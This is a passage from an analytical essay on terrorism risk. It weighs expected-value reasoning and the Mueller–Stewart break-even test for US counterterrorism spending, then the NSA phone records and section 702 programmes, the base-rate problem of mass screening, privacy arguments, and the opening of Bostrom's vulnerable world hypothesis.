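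The most useful approach is to count the disasters that precautions may cause. Hiller and Hasan propose a "many muggers" reply in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023). If one stranger might kill 10^30 people because you refuse to pay, another might kill as many because you gave in, and you have no good reason to think the first more likely. This reply preserves expected value reasoning but isn't guaranteed to defeat the mugger's argument, because the two chances may not be exactly equal, and with so many lives at stake the slightest difference would matter.

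For terrorism the chances needn't cancel out, because people know roughly how an attack could happen and some of the ways a war can make attacks more likely. The method therefore requires officials to estimate both risks. They can abuse it by inventing a disaster to block any policy they dislike, but it would have been a good discipline in 2003, when the main danger came from the invasion of Iraq, which was meant as a precaution.

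### Insurable risks and vanishing ones

These puzzles don't justify dismissing a 1% or 0.1% yearly chance of an attack. A homeowner with a 0.1% yearly chance of losing a $300,000 house has an expected loss of $300 a year, and may sensibly pay somewhat more than that for insurance. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the same point about AI disasters, arguing that Pascal's mugging is irrelevant when the claimed probabilities are far from tiny.

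The table shows what various yearly chances would mean for an attack that killed a million people.

| Yearly chance | Chance of at least one in fifty years | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 60,000 | 0.08% | 17 |
| 1 in 10^20 | Less than 1 in 10^18 | Practically none |

The third row shows the chance that the historical power law gives with an exponent of 2.4. Even that chance is a million billion times higher than the one in the mugging example. A single precaution will remove only part of the danger, but the paradoxes still don't arise. If a programme reduced a 0.1% yearly chance by a thousandth, it would prevent one expected death a year, and an official could compare that benefit with the programme's cost in the ordinary way.

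### When the estimate itself is wrong

Very small estimates have another weakness, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain. An expert who calculates that a disaster has a one in a billion chance has really found its chance if the calculation is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

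Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the expert's argument contains a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The chance of a flawed argument followed by disaster is then one in a million, which is a thousand times the expert's estimate. Almost all the danger therefore comes from the possibility that the expert is wrong.

Serious flaws are common enough for this to matter. One study estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues also examined a safety analysis for an American particle collider, which put the yearly risk of destroying the Earth below two in a billion. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error in each would give the whole argument a 0.3% chance of being wrong, far higher than the reported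 risk. Other researchers found a flaw after the collider had been running for five years, though their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a similar disaster at a later collider below one in 10^40, a degree of confidence that no human argument can support.

Critics object that this reasoning could forbid anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that because there is no plausible way for dropping the pencil to cause a disaster, holding it seems just as likely to cause one, so the two risks balance. They also point out that a second, independent safety argument helps a great deal, because both arguments would have to fail.

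The correction hardly affects moderate risks. It might turn an estimate of 10% into 10.001%. For very high estimates, doubt about the argument lowers the probability instead. The physicist Richard Garwin, for example, estimated a 20% yearly chance of a nuclear explosion in a Western city, and he should probably have lowered that figure to allow for errors in his own reasoning.

The estimate of one attack in 60,000 years is low enough for the correction to matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the historical curve is a bad guide to attacks that kill a million people, and that the true yearly chance in that case is 0.1%. The combined chance is then about one in 8,700 a year, and the expected toll rises from 17 deaths a year to 115. About 100 of those deaths come from the two guessed figures, 10% and 0.1%, so better evidence on them would be more useful than a more precise exponent.

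## The test of costs and benefits for US homeland security

Posner's method of working backwards from spending to probability also applies to terrorism. Officials who can't estimate the chance of an attack can still calculate how high it would have to be for a security measure to be worth its cost. John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, a civil engineer, have done this for much of US spending on domestic security since 2001.

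### The break-even probability

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, multiply three terms to get a measure's yearly benefit:

benefit = *p* × *L* × *R*

Here *p* is the yearly chance of a successful attack if the measure did not exist. It combines the first two factors in the formula for expected harm, attempts per year and the chance that an attempt succeeds. *L* is the loss from a successful attack in dollars, including deaths, damage to property and indirect losses such as cancelled travel. *R* is the share of the risk that the measure removes, either by stopping attacks or by making them less harmful. If the measure costs *C* a year, it pays when *p* × *L* × *R* is greater than *C*. Dividing by *L* × *R* gives the break-even probability, the lowest yearly chance of an attack at which the measure is worth its cost:

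break-even *p* = *C* ÷ (*L* × *R*)

Suppose a measure costs $10 million a year and removes a fifth of the risk of a $1 billion attack. The break-even probability is 10 ÷ (1,000 × 0.2), or 5% a year. Officials should pay for the measure if they expect such an attack more often than once in twenty years. If the formula gives a number above one, the result is the number of attacks per year rather than a probability.

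Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, recommend this approach because the analyst calculates the probability instead of guessing it. Officials then decide, with expert advice, whether the actual probability is higher. The analyst still has to estimate *L* and *R*.

### What the extra spending had to prevent

Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, estimate that yearly spending on domestic counterterrorism rose by $75 billion in the decade after September 11, from about $25 billion. Federal agencies accounted for $50 billion of the rise, intelligence for $15 billion, and state and local governments for $10 billion. They assume that the older measures and a more alert public remove 45% of the risk and the new spending removes another 50%.

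| Attack | Loss | Attacks without any security measures, at break-even | Attacks the new spending must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year | 150 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year | 15 a year |
| September 11 | $200 billion | 3 every four years | 1 about every three years |
| Nuclear bomb at a major port | $1 trillion | 1 in 7 years | 1 in 13 years |
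| Nuclear bomb in central New York | $5 trillion | 1 in 33 years | 1 in 67 years |

The last column is the cost divided by the loss, so it doesn't depend on the guess about *R*. Mueller and Stewart conclude that the rise in spending was probably too large, because it would have had to prevent an implausible number of attacks to justify its cost. Mueller's *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (Cato Institute, 2022) repeats the result and adds that even if each life is valued at $15 million, double the usual figure, domestic counterterrorism would have to prevent about 4,800 deaths a year. Islamist and far-right terrorists together had killed about a dozen people a year in the United States since 2001.

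The $75 billion leaves out some large losses. Passengers lose time in airport queues, and driving to avoid those queues leads to an estimated 500 extra road deaths a year. People may also lose privacy gradually as agencies find new uses for data. For example, *How TSA passenger screening became an immigration enforcement tool* (Figueroa, 2026) reports a formal agreement that lets immigration officers make wider use of airline passengers' details.

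The figure would be hard to update because the Department of Homeland Security does much besides counterterrorism. *Homeland Security*, a summary of the department's 2026 funding bill by House Appropriations Committee Democrats, lists $64.2 billion, including $18.3 billion for customs and border protection and $10.3 billion for immigration enforcement.

### Cockpit doors and air marshals

The method is more convincing when it compares two measures against the same danger. After September 11, airlines fitted stronger cockpit doors, and the government greatly expanded the air marshal service, which puts armed officers on some flights. Stewart and Mueller, in *Assessing the risks, costs and benefits of United States aviation security measures* (2008), calculated the cost per life saved. The costs and risk reductions below come from Boing Boing's *Using cost-benefit to evaluate aviation security*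 (2008), and the last row applies the break-even formula to them.

| | Cockpit doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $40 million | $900 million |
| Share of risk removed | 16.67% | 1.67% |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180 million |
| Break-even chance of a $200 billion attack | 0.12% a year (once in 830 years) | 27% a year (once in 4 years) |

American regulators usually accept a cost of $1 million to $10 million per life saved, so hardened cockpit doors easily pass and air marshals fail. By these figures, about 300 people a year would die without the two measures, as many as if an attack like September 11 happened every ten years, so the marshals fail even if such attacks are fairly common.

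The estimates of *R* are still largely judgement. The Mershon Center's *Mueller, Stewart publish new book on airline security* (2017) reports that Mueller and Stewart later put the marshals' share at 0.2%, about an eighth of the earlier figure. In their 2013 paper, which considered the marshals alongside other security measures, the marshals would need to face more than two attacks a year that would otherwise succeed to pay for themselves. An eightfold error could easily reverse the result of a closer comparison, but it hardly matters when one measure costs over 200 times as much per life saved as the other.

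Mueller and Stewart judge the FBI's counterterrorism work, which cost about $3 billion a year, more favorably. Assuming it removed 90% of the risk, it would pay for itself if an attack like September 11 would otherwise happen once in sixty years. They accept that some people will find this plausible. The FBI can also move its agents when the threat changes, which gives it an advantage over measures like cockpit doors that protect only one target.

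### The National Research Council's criticism

The National Research Council's 2010 report supports Mueller and Stewart's complaint that the department spent money without knowing what it was buying. The committee advised placing "only low confidence" in most of the department's risk analyses. In one demonstration, which used invented data for downtown Chicago, new protections were credited with a "31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability". The committee could not tell what had fallen by 31%. It also noted that if the two scores behind this figure were accurate only to within 20%, the protections might have made things worse.

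Mueller and Stewart found a more basic mistake by the department, described in a study by the Congressional Research Service. The department had often scored a target out of 80 for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, scored it out of 20 for the likelihood of an attack, and added the two scores. A vulnerable and important target could therefore qualify for protection even if nobody would ever attack it. Multiplying the scores would have given that target a zero.

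But the committee's criticism also applies to Mueller and Stewart. It said that officials should not estimate terrorism risk by simply multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequences, because attackers respond to defences. Suppose guards remove 90% of the risk at a stadium, but half of the attackers they deter do equal damage at a shopping centre instead. The guards then remove only 45% of the total risk, and the break-even probability doubles. In this case, the simple formula overstates the guards' benefit, so correcting it would strengthen Mueller and Stewart's conclusion. They also doubt that many terrorists are clever enough to adapt much.

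The committee's second warning was that combining terrorism and natural disasters in a single measure of risk would probably mislead. This is harder for Mueller and Stewart to answer, because they convert everything into dollars. The committee was more hopeful about comparing different ways to reduce risk, so Mueller and Stewart's comparison of cockpit doors and air marshals is more reliable than their verdict on the whole $75 billion.

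### Are attacks rare because of the spending?

Defenders of the spending say it may be why there have been so few attacks. The formula accounts for this, since *p* is the chance of an attack without the measure. Mueller and Stewart's assumptions also provide a way to check the objection. If 300 attacks like the Boston bombing would happen each year without security, and all measures together stop 95% of them, 15 would still succeed every year. In their 2018 count, Islamist extremists made 124 plots in the United States from September 2001 to the end of 2017 and carried out only 27 in any form. Mueller and Stewart estimate that if the 97 foiled plots had gone ahead, terrorists might have killed 12 or 18 people a year instead of six.

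Officials often claim to have stopped other plots that they can't discuss. The journalist Dana Priest asked them for descriptions, even general ones, to publish in the Washington Post and received none. There were also few plots in the months after September 11, before most of the new measures were in place.

The record since 2001 is much less informative about larger attacks. For the spending to break even, three attacks on the scale of September 11 would have to happen every four years without any security. If security measures stopped 95% of them, one would succeed about every 27 years, and there would be a 39% chance of seeing none in the 25 years since 2001. The record is therefore compatible with the spending having paid for itself by preventing such attacks. However, the new measures would have had to prevent about nine of them, and the known plots offer little evidence that they did.

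Mueller and Stewart argue that determined terrorists can always choose another target. This is a good argument about people who want to kill a few strangers, but it is weaker for those who want to kill a million. They have far fewer options, and an easy target is no substitute if attacking it couldn't kill that many people.

### Fear and political damage

Another objection is that deaths and damaged buildings are only part of the harm, because terrorism also frightens millions of people and can push governments into costly mistakes. Mueller and Stewart's figures already include much of this wider harm. Lives account for only $20 billion of the $200 billion loss on September 11. For the Boston bombing, their 2018 article values the three lives lost at about $25 million, a twentieth of the total.

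They also think people exaggerate how much terrorism changes behaviour. About a quarter of Americans told pollsters that September 11 had permanently changed the way they lived, yet cinema attendance rose from 1.42 billion in 2000 to 1.64 billion in 2002. Hotels in Orlando were slightly fuller in early 2017 than a year earlier, before the 2016 shooting there.

Political overreaction can cost far more than the attack. Domestic security might be worth $75 billion a year if it prevented an unnecessary war, but after September 11 the United States paid for both. Mueller and Stewart argue that leaders have more freedom to show restraint than they think. Ronald Reagan withdrew American troops from Lebanon after a bombing killed 241 of them in 1983, and he won re-election in 1984.

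This evidence is reassuring about attacks of the usual size, but we can infer much less from it about how a country would behave after an attack that killed a million people.

### Fish's objection to the bathtub comparison

Mueller and Stewart often point out that more Americans drown in bathtubs than die in terrorist attacks. In *Why It Is Not Unreasonable to Fear Terrorism* (2023), Fish argues that such comparisons are misleading, partly because they use the risk to each person. He imagines a household toxin whose risk of killing any given person falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. He then imagines a gunman about to fire one bullet into a crowd of 1,000 when another 9,000 people join it. The risk to each person falls by the same amount in both cases, but the gunman is as dangerous as before.

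Fish also thinks different kinds of death call for different responses. People accept the risks of driving because they benefit from it, whereas a terrorist deliberately uses the victims as a means to an end. Protecting people from violence is one of the state's basic duties, while people are partly responsible for avoiding accidents at home. He adds that fear of terrorism can be reasonable even when the odds are tiny, because terrorists choose their victims more or less at random and nobody has a particular reason to feel safe.

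Mueller and Stewart reply that lightning and rare diseases bring no benefits either, and governments spend little on them when they kill few people. This reply addresses the objection about benefits but not the one about violence. The break-even formula is less vulnerable to Fish's objections than the bathtub comparison, because it uses the total loss rather than the risk to each person. A government could also give extra weight to deliberate killing, but even if it counted the loss from each attack ten times, the new spending would have to prevent fifteen attacks like the Boston bombing every year to break even.

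The duty to prevent violence also covers ordinary murder, which killed 15,809 people in the United States in 2014. According to the economist Veronique de Rugy, by 2008 the country was spending $15 billion more on homeland security than on fighting all crime. Most murderers have a reason to choose their particular victim, so Fish could argue that most people needn't fear them. That explains why people fear terrorism more than murder, but not why the country should spend more to prevent it. Fish himself says that a real threat doesn't justify every measure against it, and that respect for people's rights shouldn't depend on how large the threat is.

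### A loss a hundred times as large

The conclusion about the $75 billion could change if a much worse attack is possible. If an attack did $20 trillion in damage, a hundred times as much as September 11, the break-even rate would fall by a factor of a hundred, but only if the spending were as good at stopping this attack as a smaller one.

| Share of risk removed | Break-even for a $200 billion attack | Break-even for a $20 trillion attack |
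|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 every four years | 1 in 133 years |
| 5% | 7.5 a year | 1 in 13 years |
| 0.5% | 75 a year | 3 every four years |

If the spending removes half the risk of an attack like September 11 but only 0.5% of the risk of the larger attack, the smaller reduction in risk offsets the larger attack's greater harm. Airport screening and guards at public buildings might do almost nothing against an attack carried out elsewhere. Mueller and Stewart similarly argue that people who fear nuclear terrorism should spend money on preventing it rather than on general protection.

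The result also depends on how likely such an attack is. Graham Allison's 2004 forecast of a nuclear attack on America implied a yearly chance of at least 6.7%. If the $75 billion halved the risk of a $5 trillion attack, it would pay for itself at a yearly chance of 3%, less than half of what Allison's forecast implied. Anyone who believed Allison could therefore accept the formula and still support the spending.

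At $7 million per life, an attack that killed a million people would cost $7 trillion in lives alone. If the spending removed half the risk, the break-even probability would be 2.1% a year. The historical power law, even after the earlier allowance for the possibility that it is wrong, gave a chance of about one in 8,700 a year for the whole world, nearly 190 times lower.

A cheaper and more specific measure can pass the test much more easily. Project BioShield, the American fund for medical countermeasures, cost about $560 million a year. If it reduced the risk of a $7 trillion biological attack by 10%, it would pay for itself if such an attack would otherwise happen at least once every 1,250 years. If it reduced the risk by only 1%, the attack would have to happen at least once every 125 years.

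## The US phone records programme and the limits of mass data collection

Mueller and Stewart's figures leave out the loss of privacy, which is the main harm done by some security measures. From 2001 to 2015 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the American government, collected records of most phone calls in the United States and searched them for links to terrorists. An independent board later examined the classified files, so outsiders know more about this programme's results than about those of most intelligence programmes.

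### How the NSA searched the records

The NSA began collecting phone records soon after September 11 on the president's authority alone. In May 2006 it moved the programme under section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, renewed its approval about every ninety days. Phone companies sent new records every day, showing which numbers had called each other, when, and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept them for five years.

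On 5 June 2013 The Guardian revealed the programme, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Thirteen senators then asked an independent federal agency to investigate. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) explains how the searches worked. An analyst began with a "seed", usually a phone number, after one of 22 designated officials had agreed that there was reasonable suspicion of a link to a terrorist organisation. Software then found every number in contact with the seed (one hop), every number in contact with those (two hops), and every number in contact with those in turn (three hops). If each number has 75 new contacts, the third hop brings in

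75 × 75 × 75 ≈ 420,000 numbers.

The NSA used about 300 seeds in 2012. The Board estimated that the stored results of searches from those seeds would cover more than 120 million phone numbers. Analysts could search these results without any suspicion about the number they were looking up.

Starting from a suspect makes sense because terrorists are much more common among a terrorist's contacts than in the general population. But the advantage shrinks with each hop. If a suspect phones nine accomplices, they make up about one in eight of his 75 direct contacts, but only about one in 47,000 of the numbers at the third hop. The method also depends on terrorists phoning each other, so it is least useful against someone who acts alone.

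### Twelve success stories

After the leak, the intelligence agencies compiled a list of 54 counterterrorism successes, 12 of which involved the phone records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board studied these 12 and sorted them by how the records had helped, with some cases falling into more than one category.

| Kind of help | Cases |
|---|---|
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
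| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no American link | 5 |
| Supplying quick leads in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Showing that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Discovering a plot | 0 |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

In nearly all the cases in the first row, the FBI had obtained the same details by other means. The one newly identified suspect was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego man later convicted of sending money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He wasn't planning an attack, and the FBI had investigated him before. The NSA found him by tracking one Somali number, so asking phone companies for that number's records might have worked as well.

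Officials often defended the programme by citing the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA discovered the plot by reading emails that Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, had sent to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan. The phone records later supplied one number, which belonged to an accomplice the FBI already knew about.

The Board found no investigation of a threat to the United States in which the phone records had changed the outcome. It voted three to two to recommend ending the programme.

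The programme discovered no plots in seven years, which is better evidence about its effectiveness than the absence of a catastrophe, because there were many plots to discover. Mueller and Stewart's count implies about 50 Islamist plots in the United States in an average seven years. If the records had the same chance of exposing each plot, finding none rules out a chance above about 6% per plot, at the 95% confidence level. This estimate is rough, because informants and other methods exposed some plots before the records could have helped.

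### The government's defence

The U.S. government's *Bulk Collection of Telephony Metadata under Section 215* (2013) argued that the law on business records allowed the programme. The Board disagreed, reasoning that if everyone's calls are relevant to an investigation, the word "relevant" sets no limit.

The practical arguments for the programme were stronger. The NSA could search its own database almost instantly, whereas a request to each phone company could take days. It also kept records for longer than the eighteen months required of the companies. Searching several hops at once could also link two suspects through a third person whom investigators had no reason to suspect. But the Board found no case in which these advantages had produced a result that investigators couldn't have obtained otherwise.

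Officials also argued that the programme might have prevented the September 11 attacks. In early 2000 the NSA listened to calls between an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen and Khalid al-Mihdhar, a future hijacker, without knowing that he was in San Diego. A database of American calls would have shown where he was. The Board replied that the NSA already had the Yemeni number and could have asked phone companies who was calling it. The CIA also knew that al-Mihdhar had an American visa but didn't tell the FBI.

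The programme gave no warning of the subway plot, the attempt to bomb an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, or the failed car bomb in Times Square in 2010. These plots, though small, count against the comparison some officials made between the programme and fire insurance, which is worth having even if the house never burns down.

In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 did not authorise the programme. Congress banned bulk collection of phone records the next month, and the NSA stopped that November. Under the replacement, phone companies kept the records and the NSA asked for those connected to particular suspects. It is unclear how much this protected privacy. In 2020 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that analysts had used 164,682 search terms linked to Americans in one year, compared with about 300 approved terms in total in 2012. The difference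 may be partly because analysts no longer needed approval in advance.

### Section 702

The NSA read Zazi's emails under a different law, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. This law allows the government to obtain from American companies the calls and messages of foreigners outside the United States. A court approves the general procedures once a year but doesn't approve each target. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025. The government chooses whom to target rather than collecting everyone's messages, but it also collects the messages that Americans send to those targets.

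In July 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board judged this programme much more favourably than the phone records programme, finding its core lawful and valuable. The Board counted about 30 cases in which the surveillance had provided the first clue to an unknown terrorist or plot. The difference is unsurprising, because messages reveal more about a plan than a list of calls does, and terrorists are much more common among the foreigners analysts select than in a country's whole population.

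Even so, Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026. Existing court orders remain valid until they run out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The Brennan Center, which campaigns for stronger privacy protection, dates the latest approval to 17 March 2026, so collection can continue until March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, which would hardly be feasible for 350,000 targets.

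Supporters stress how much officials rely on the programme. Democrats on the House intelligence committee say it contributed to 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing (HPSCI Minority, *One-Page Fact Sheet*, 2026). This shows that officials find the programme useful, but not how many attacks it helps them prevent.

The main dispute is whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected messages for information about Americans. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the community news site anoni.net, counts 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The government described the rise of about a third from 2024 to 2025 as a slight increase. In February 2025 a federal judge became the first to rule that these searches generally require a warrant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United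 States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*, and the government's powers now depend partly on the appeal.

In November 2026 the heads of the intelligence agencies asked Congress to restore the law, and some members wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that leading Democrats on the intelligence committees hoped to renew the law before the new Congress takes office. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long campaigned for a warrant requirement, opposed renewing it without major reforms. By 18 November Congress had not decided whether to include the law in the defence bill.

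### Three million false suspects

The NSA told the Board that it never searched the phone records for suspicious patterns. Each search began with a particular number or other search term. But a government that holds data on everyone could also screen everyone for such patterns. People who fear lone attackers have the most reason to want this, since such an attacker may have no suspicious contacts.

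As in the earlier example, suppose one person in a million is plotting mass murder, or 300 in a country of 300 million. This time the test is less accurate, catching 99% of plotters and flagging 1% of innocent people. It flags 297 plotters and about 3 million innocent people, so only about one flagged person in 10,000 is a plotter.

More tests can help if their errors are independent. The table shows what would happen if investigators gave each flagged person another test with the same accuracy.

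| Tests | Plotters flagged by every test | Innocent people flagged by every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 297 | 3,000,000 |
| 2 | 294 | 30,000 |
| 3 | 291 | 300 |

After three tests, about half of the remaining suspects are plotters. In practice, the tests would tend to flag the same innocent people. A journalist who contacts extremists, or a chemist with unusual purchases and travel, may look suspicious in every set of data. So investigators themselves would probably have to look into a large share of the 3 million people.

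If each investigation costs $1,000 and society values a life at $10 million, the sum is simple:

3,000,000 × $1,000 = $3 billion

$3 billion ÷ $10 million = 300 lives

The investigations are worth the money if they save about 300 lives a year, or roughly one for each plotter flagged. That is far more than the dozen or so people a year whom Islamist and far-right terrorists have killed in the United States since 2001, but far fewer than a catastrophe would kill. If the investigations were certain to stop an attack that would kill a million people, they would be worth the money even if the yearly chance of such an attack were only 0.03%, or one attack in about 3,300 years. If the yearly chance were 1%, they would be worth the money even if they stopped only 3% of such attacks.

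But if the earlier estimate of 115 expected deaths a year from such attacks worldwide is right, even perfect prevention wouldn't justify the $3 billion.

### What the sum leaves out

The $3 billion covers only the investigators' work. If each of the 300 million people would pay $100 a year to keep their data from the government, the loss of privacy costs another $30 billion. The investigations would then have to save 3,300 lives a year instead of 300. The $100 is an invented figure, but leaving privacy out of the calculation means valuing it at zero.

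Lists of calls can do harm even though they contain no conversations. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board gives the example of someone who calls an HIV testing service, then a doctor, then a health insurer within an hour. The board also expected people to change their behaviour. For instance, a source may not phone a journalist if the government keeps a record of the call.

The expected harm from abuse is harder to estimate because abuse, like the attacks themselves, may be rare and very harmful. The Board's chairman, Medine (2014), told Congress in *Statement of David Medine* that the Board had seen no sign of officials using the phone records to harass or blackmail anyone, but that the government's history made the danger more than theoretical. In the 1960s, for example, the FBI bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and sent him an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him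 to kill himself. A database of everyone's contacts would make such a campaign easier. If officials count the small chance of a terrible attack, they should also count the small chance that a terrible government would abuse the records.

The sum also assumes that the government can find enough investigators and that a $1,000 investigation can expose a plotter. The Cipher Brief's *Costs and Consequences of Counterterrorism* estimates that watching one suspect around the clock takes 20 to 25 people. At that rate, watching 3 million suspects would take at least 60 million people, a fifth of the country's population. A quick check of each suspect would be affordable but might miss the plotters.

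Security services already have more suspects than they can watch. The British authorities knew of Salman Abedi before he killed 22 people at a concert in Manchester in 2017, but they hadn't moved him to the smaller group they were watching closely. A parliamentary committee found that they had missed signs that he belonged in it. Adding thousands of false suspects for every real one would make this kind of mistake more likely. The test in the example flags 99% of plotters, but investigators could stop a far smaller share.

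### Can a computer learn what a plotter looks like?

The assumption that a test would wrongly flag only 1% of innocent people may also be too optimistic. Machine learning programs, which find patterns in examples, can predict fairly well where thieves will steal cars, because police have records of thousands of thefts. Terrorist attacks are much rarer and vary more in motive, planning and method.

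In a country with one plotter per million people, a program meant to identify plotters could be right 99.9999% of the time by calling everyone innocent. Engineers can correct for this imbalance by training the program on similar numbers of plotters and innocent people, but the training data then include only a tiny sample of the many ways in which innocent people can be unusual. Adding more details about each person creates another problem. Twenty yes-or-no details have more than a million possible combinations, and a few hundred past attackers can represent very few of them. If engineers test 10,000 irrelevant details at the 1% significance level, about 100 will appear to be linked to terrorism by chance.

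An agency could get more examples by adding everyone on its watch lists, but those lists contain many innocent people, and the program would learn to repeat the mistakes. The program might also classify the examples accurately but make many errors when applied to the public. The National Research Council had already concluded in 2008 that identifying terrorists automatically through data mining was not feasible.

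Newer AI weakens part of this case. Large language models are trained on so much ordinary text that they may be able to detect a threat in a message without thousands of examples written by terrorists. They also make reading messages cheap. If a check cost $1 instead of $1,000, checking 3 million people would cost $3 million a year, which would be worth the money if it saved one life about every three years.

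But reading messages more cheaply doesn't reduce the number of innocent people flagged. For half of the flagged people to be plotters, the test could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in a million, 10,000 times fewer than in the example. An agency could measure that error rate on ordinary people, but not how many plotters the test would catch, because nobody has yet carried out the kind of attack that Myhrvold fears and there are no examples to try it on. A model also can't read a plan that someone never wrote down. Cheap reading also removes a practical protection, since no government could previously afford to have someone read everyone's messages.

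### Is there a balance to strike?

The 9/11 Commission called the choice between security and liberty "a false choice", because a successful attack would endanger liberty too. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule accept that a government can sometimes have more of both, by dropping a policy that restricts people without protecting them. Once it has dropped all such policies, they argue, more security requires giving up some liberty, and a greater threat justifies giving up more.

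Posner and Vermeule also think that governments strike this balance reasonably well, and no worse in emergencies than at other times. Critics say that frightened officials overreact and that emergency powers tend to become permanent. Posner and Vermeule reply that fear can also make people attend to real dangers, that governments have often given up wartime powers, and that judges make mistakes too. They conclude that courts, which know less about the threat, should usually defer to the executive.

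The phone programme is mostly evidence against this confidence in the executive. It ran for over a decade and, in the Board's view, narrower requests could have produced almost everything it did. By Posner and Vermeule's own account, the government could therefore have given people more liberty with little loss of security. They could point out that Congress ended the programme, but it acted after a leak, not because officials had found the programme inadequate. Outside scrutiny is also fragile. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

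Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, criticised the image of a balance between the two in a 2003 article, *Security and Liberty*. He points out that the people who lose liberty are often not the ones who gain security. A majority may easily accept harsh measures that fall mainly on a minority. In the dispute over section 702, for example, the proposed warrant would protect only Americans, and the government could still search foreigners' messages without one.

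Waldron also argues that restricting liberty makes the state more powerful, so people become less secure against the state even if they become safer from terrorists. He asks for evidence that a restriction works, because people who are afraid may want the government to do something whether or not it helps. He also objects that rights are supposed to hold even when overriding them would be convenient. This last objection is the hardest to maintain if a million lives are at stake, and many defenders of rights would allow an exception then. But the exception would apply only to measures that are likely to prevent the catastrophe, so it would still require evidence that a measure is likely to work.

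Daniel Solove, a law professor who specialises in privacy, thinks that people usually favour security over privacy because they misunderstand privacy. In *Nothing to Hide* (2011), he rejects the idea that only people with guilty secrets need it. He compares the harm more to Kafka's *The Trial*, where officials use information about a man to make decisions he can neither understand nor challenge, than to Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where people know that the government may be watching. An innocent person among the 3 million would be in much the same position as Kafka's character. Solove also argues that privacy benefits society as well as individuals, so it is misleading to weigh one person's embarrassment against everyone's safety.

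He also thinks people compare the wrong options. The choice is often between a search with a judge's approval and one without, and rarely between a search and no search, so privacy should be weighed only against the security lost by requiring approval. If agents applied for a warrant for every section 702 search, they would file about twenty applications a day at the 2025 rate of 7,413 searches a year. Opponents of a warrant requirement reply that a search is most useful early on, when agents have a lead but too little evidence to persuade a judge. Whether they are right depends on how many of the 7,413 searches exposed a threat that agents would otherwise have missed, and the published totals don't show this.

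## Nick Bostrom's "easy nukes" and the case for total surveillance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether civilisation might one day need a system that watches people in their homes, which would go further than the NSA's collection of phone records.

### A bomb that anyone could build

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which made the atomic bomb possible. A bomb turned out to need materials that are very hard to produce, so only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Bostrom asks what would have happened if Szilard had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear weapon from a few common objects.

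Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he would have had to explain the danger to persuade other physicists not to publish similar work, and that would have spread the secret. If he had convinced the American government, it might have closed every university physics department. The dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery independently.

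The government could also have tried to confiscate the objects, but they would have been in every home. Bostrom expects people would have destroyed many cities out of hatred, for extortion, or just to see what would happen. In his optimistic version, the survivors leave the cities, give up electricity and live with informants, police raids and summary executions. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can make a bomb any more. If civilisation recovered, the danger would return, because people would remember the method or rediscover it.

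Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided a black ball so far through luck rather than care.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

According to the hypothesis, if technology continues to develop, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the "devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features:

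- **Limited preventive policing.** States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99% of the population strongly oppose.
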